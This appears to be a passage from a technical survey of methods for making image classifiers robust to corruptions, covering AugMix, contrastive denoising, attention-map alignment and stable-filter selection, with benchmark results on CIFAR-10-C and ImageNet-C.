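AugMix uses no noise or blur in training, and it leaves out brightness and contrast adjustments because they resemble the test corruptions. But Rusak and colleagues point out that one operation it does use, reducing the number of colour shades, looks much like JPEG compression, which is one of those corruptions.

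AugMix and DiGN complement each other. On a wider version of ResNet-18, average accuracy over 18 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C (all except Gaussian noise) was 78.9% with ordinary training, 87.7% with DiGN and 90.0% with AugMix. A loss with both consistency terms reached 92.1%, and clean accuracy rose from 94.5% to 95.9%. The combined gain on corrupted images was 13.2 points, less than the sum of the separate gains (8.8 for DiGN and 11.1 for AugMix), partly because AugMix already helps considerably with noise.

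### Contrastive denoising

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, apply the consistency idea to features instead of predictions. Before the network learns any labels, it receives each picture at two neighbouring noise levels with the same random draw. If s_ij is the cosine similarity between the feature of picture i at one level and that of picture j at the next lower level, the loss for picture i is

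−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

with τ = 0.2. It is small when the feature is much closer to that of the same picture than to those of other pictures in the batch. Each noise level is tied to the one below it, so the chain eventually links very noisy pictures to nearly clean ones. A second loss of the same form compares differently cropped and recoloured versions of clean pictures. Fine-tuning with labels then produces a separate classifier for each noise level.

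A classifier trained this way handles a noisy picture in one pass, without a separate denoiser. Lei and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of pictures for which the classifier is right and no change to the picture up to a given size can alter its answer. Their CIFAR-10 test used 500 pictures and noise of at least σ = 0.25, which is far stronger than the noise in CIFAR-10-C.

| Method | Certified accuracy, distance 0 | Certified accuracy, distance 0.5 | Time per picture |
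|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 83.0% | 43.0% | 4 s |
| Diffusion denoiser before an ordinary classifier | 79.8% | 55.0% | 52 s |
| Contrastive denoising | 83.6% | 61.4% | 16 s |

The times are long because certifying one picture takes 100,000 noisy copies. At distance 0, contrastive denoising and simple augmentation perform about equally. The advantage at distance 0.5 means the new classifier gives the same answer for a larger share of the noisy copies. The main tests do not include CIFAR-10-C, so the effect of contrastive denoising on fog or contrast is unknown.

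### Aligning attention maps

*AR2* combines retraining with a fixed clean target, which makes it the closest of these methods to feature restoration. It uses class activation maps, which show where in a picture the evidence for a class comes from. If f_k is the k-th map before global average pooling and w_k the weight that connects it to class c, the activation map is

M_c = Σ_k w_k f_k

Averaging the map M_c over all positions and adding the class's constant gives the class score. For the classes the network scores highest, the method penalizes the squared difference between the corrupted picture's map and the map that a frozen copy of the original network computes for the clean picture. Another term keeps the map that the network being trained computes for the clean picture close to the same target. Because the maps use the final layer's weights, the loss doesn't penalize feature changes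 that have no effect on the class scores being compared. These updates alternate with ordinary fine-tuning on clean and corrupted pictures.

Repairing a 34-layer network lowered its corruption error under Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C from 186% to 37%, and its clean error from 8.6% to 6.1%. But the method trains a separate network for each corruption, using that corruption at severity level 3. AugMix trains a single network for all corruptions without using any of them in training, and its corruption error under Gaussian noise is 68.5%.

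The evidence that the maps themselves matter is weak, because the fine-tuning baseline without them was probably undertrained. It lowered the error under Gaussian noise only from 186% to 166%, whereas Gaussian augmentation in Ford and colleagues' test removed 80% of the errors under shot noise, as large a reduction as the full *AR2* method achieved on Gaussian noise. On ImageNet-C, *AR2* stored one corrupted copy of each picture and reused it. Its corruption error there under Gaussian noise was 64.2%, compared with 46% for Rusak and colleagues' training with fixed Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5.

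Repairing a network for one corruption rarely made it worse on the others in CIFAR-10-C. Only 7 of 210 combinations got worse, and all seven involved a network repaired for contrast or fog. Training on Gaussian noise therefore did not cause the losses on fog and contrast that Ford and colleagues saw, perhaps because this training also included clean pictures.

### Keeping the stable filters

*Suppress and Diversify* changes the first layer directly. Yang and colleagues had found that networks lose less accuracy under corruption when they keep the first-layer channels whose output changes least. Early in training, their method compares each channel's output on clean pictures with its output on copies with altered contrast and added noise. It keeps the more stable half of the filters and replaces the rest with flipped or otherwise rearranged copies of the stable ones. The method uses the corrupted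 pictures only to choose filters, and training then continues as usual.

On ImageNet-C, the method lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 72.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.5%. Selecting filters but not replacing them raised an 18-layer network's accuracy on corrupted pictures only from 32.9% to 33.5%, and adding the replacement step raised it to 34.8%. Adding random noise to the copies' weights worked almost as well as flipping them, so how the copies differ from the originals hardly matters. The method barely lengthens training, but it improves robustness much less than well-tuned noise does. Yang and colleagues did not test it on CIFAR-10-C.

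### Combining robust training with repair

Robust training and test-time repair can work together, but their gains only partly add up. An ordinary ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% on ImageNet-C. Schneider and colleagues lowered this to 62.2% by recomputing the BN statistics, a gain of 14.5 points. Training with AugMix and another strong augmentation method lowers it to 53.6%, a gain of 23.1 points. Combining the two lowers it to 45.4%, a gain of 31.3 points, which is less than the 37.6-point sum of the separate gains.

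Yang and colleagues added their filter selection to eight test-time adaptation methods on ImageNet-C at severity level 5, with the corruptions arriving one after another. Accuracy rose in every case, by 1.25 points on average.

| Test-time method | Ordinary training | With stable filters |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh BN statistics | 31.5% | 31.9% |
| Tent | 37.3% | 38.3% |
| EATA | 42.1% | 42.6% |
| RMT | 42.2% | 44.2% |
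| AdaContrast | 34.9% | 38.1% |

Without adaptation, the stable filters raised accuracy by 3.5 points over all five levels, so adaptation seems to provide part of the same benefit. The overlap looks largest for fresh BN statistics, perhaps because stable filters mainly reduce the shifts in mean and variance that these statistics correct.

A denoiser is harder to combine with a network trained on noise, because it removes the noise the network was trained on. Lei and colleagues compared two systems that use denoisers on ImageNet. A diffusion denoiser before an ordinary classifier reached a certified accuracy of 76.2% at distance 0. DiffSmooth, which puts a denoiser before a classifier fine-tuned on Gaussian noise, reached 70.1%. DiffSmooth also takes a vote over several predictions, so the classifier's training may not be the only cause of the difference. Training on the denoiser's output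 avoids the mismatch, but in Lin's tests it gained less than two points over training on noisy pictures.
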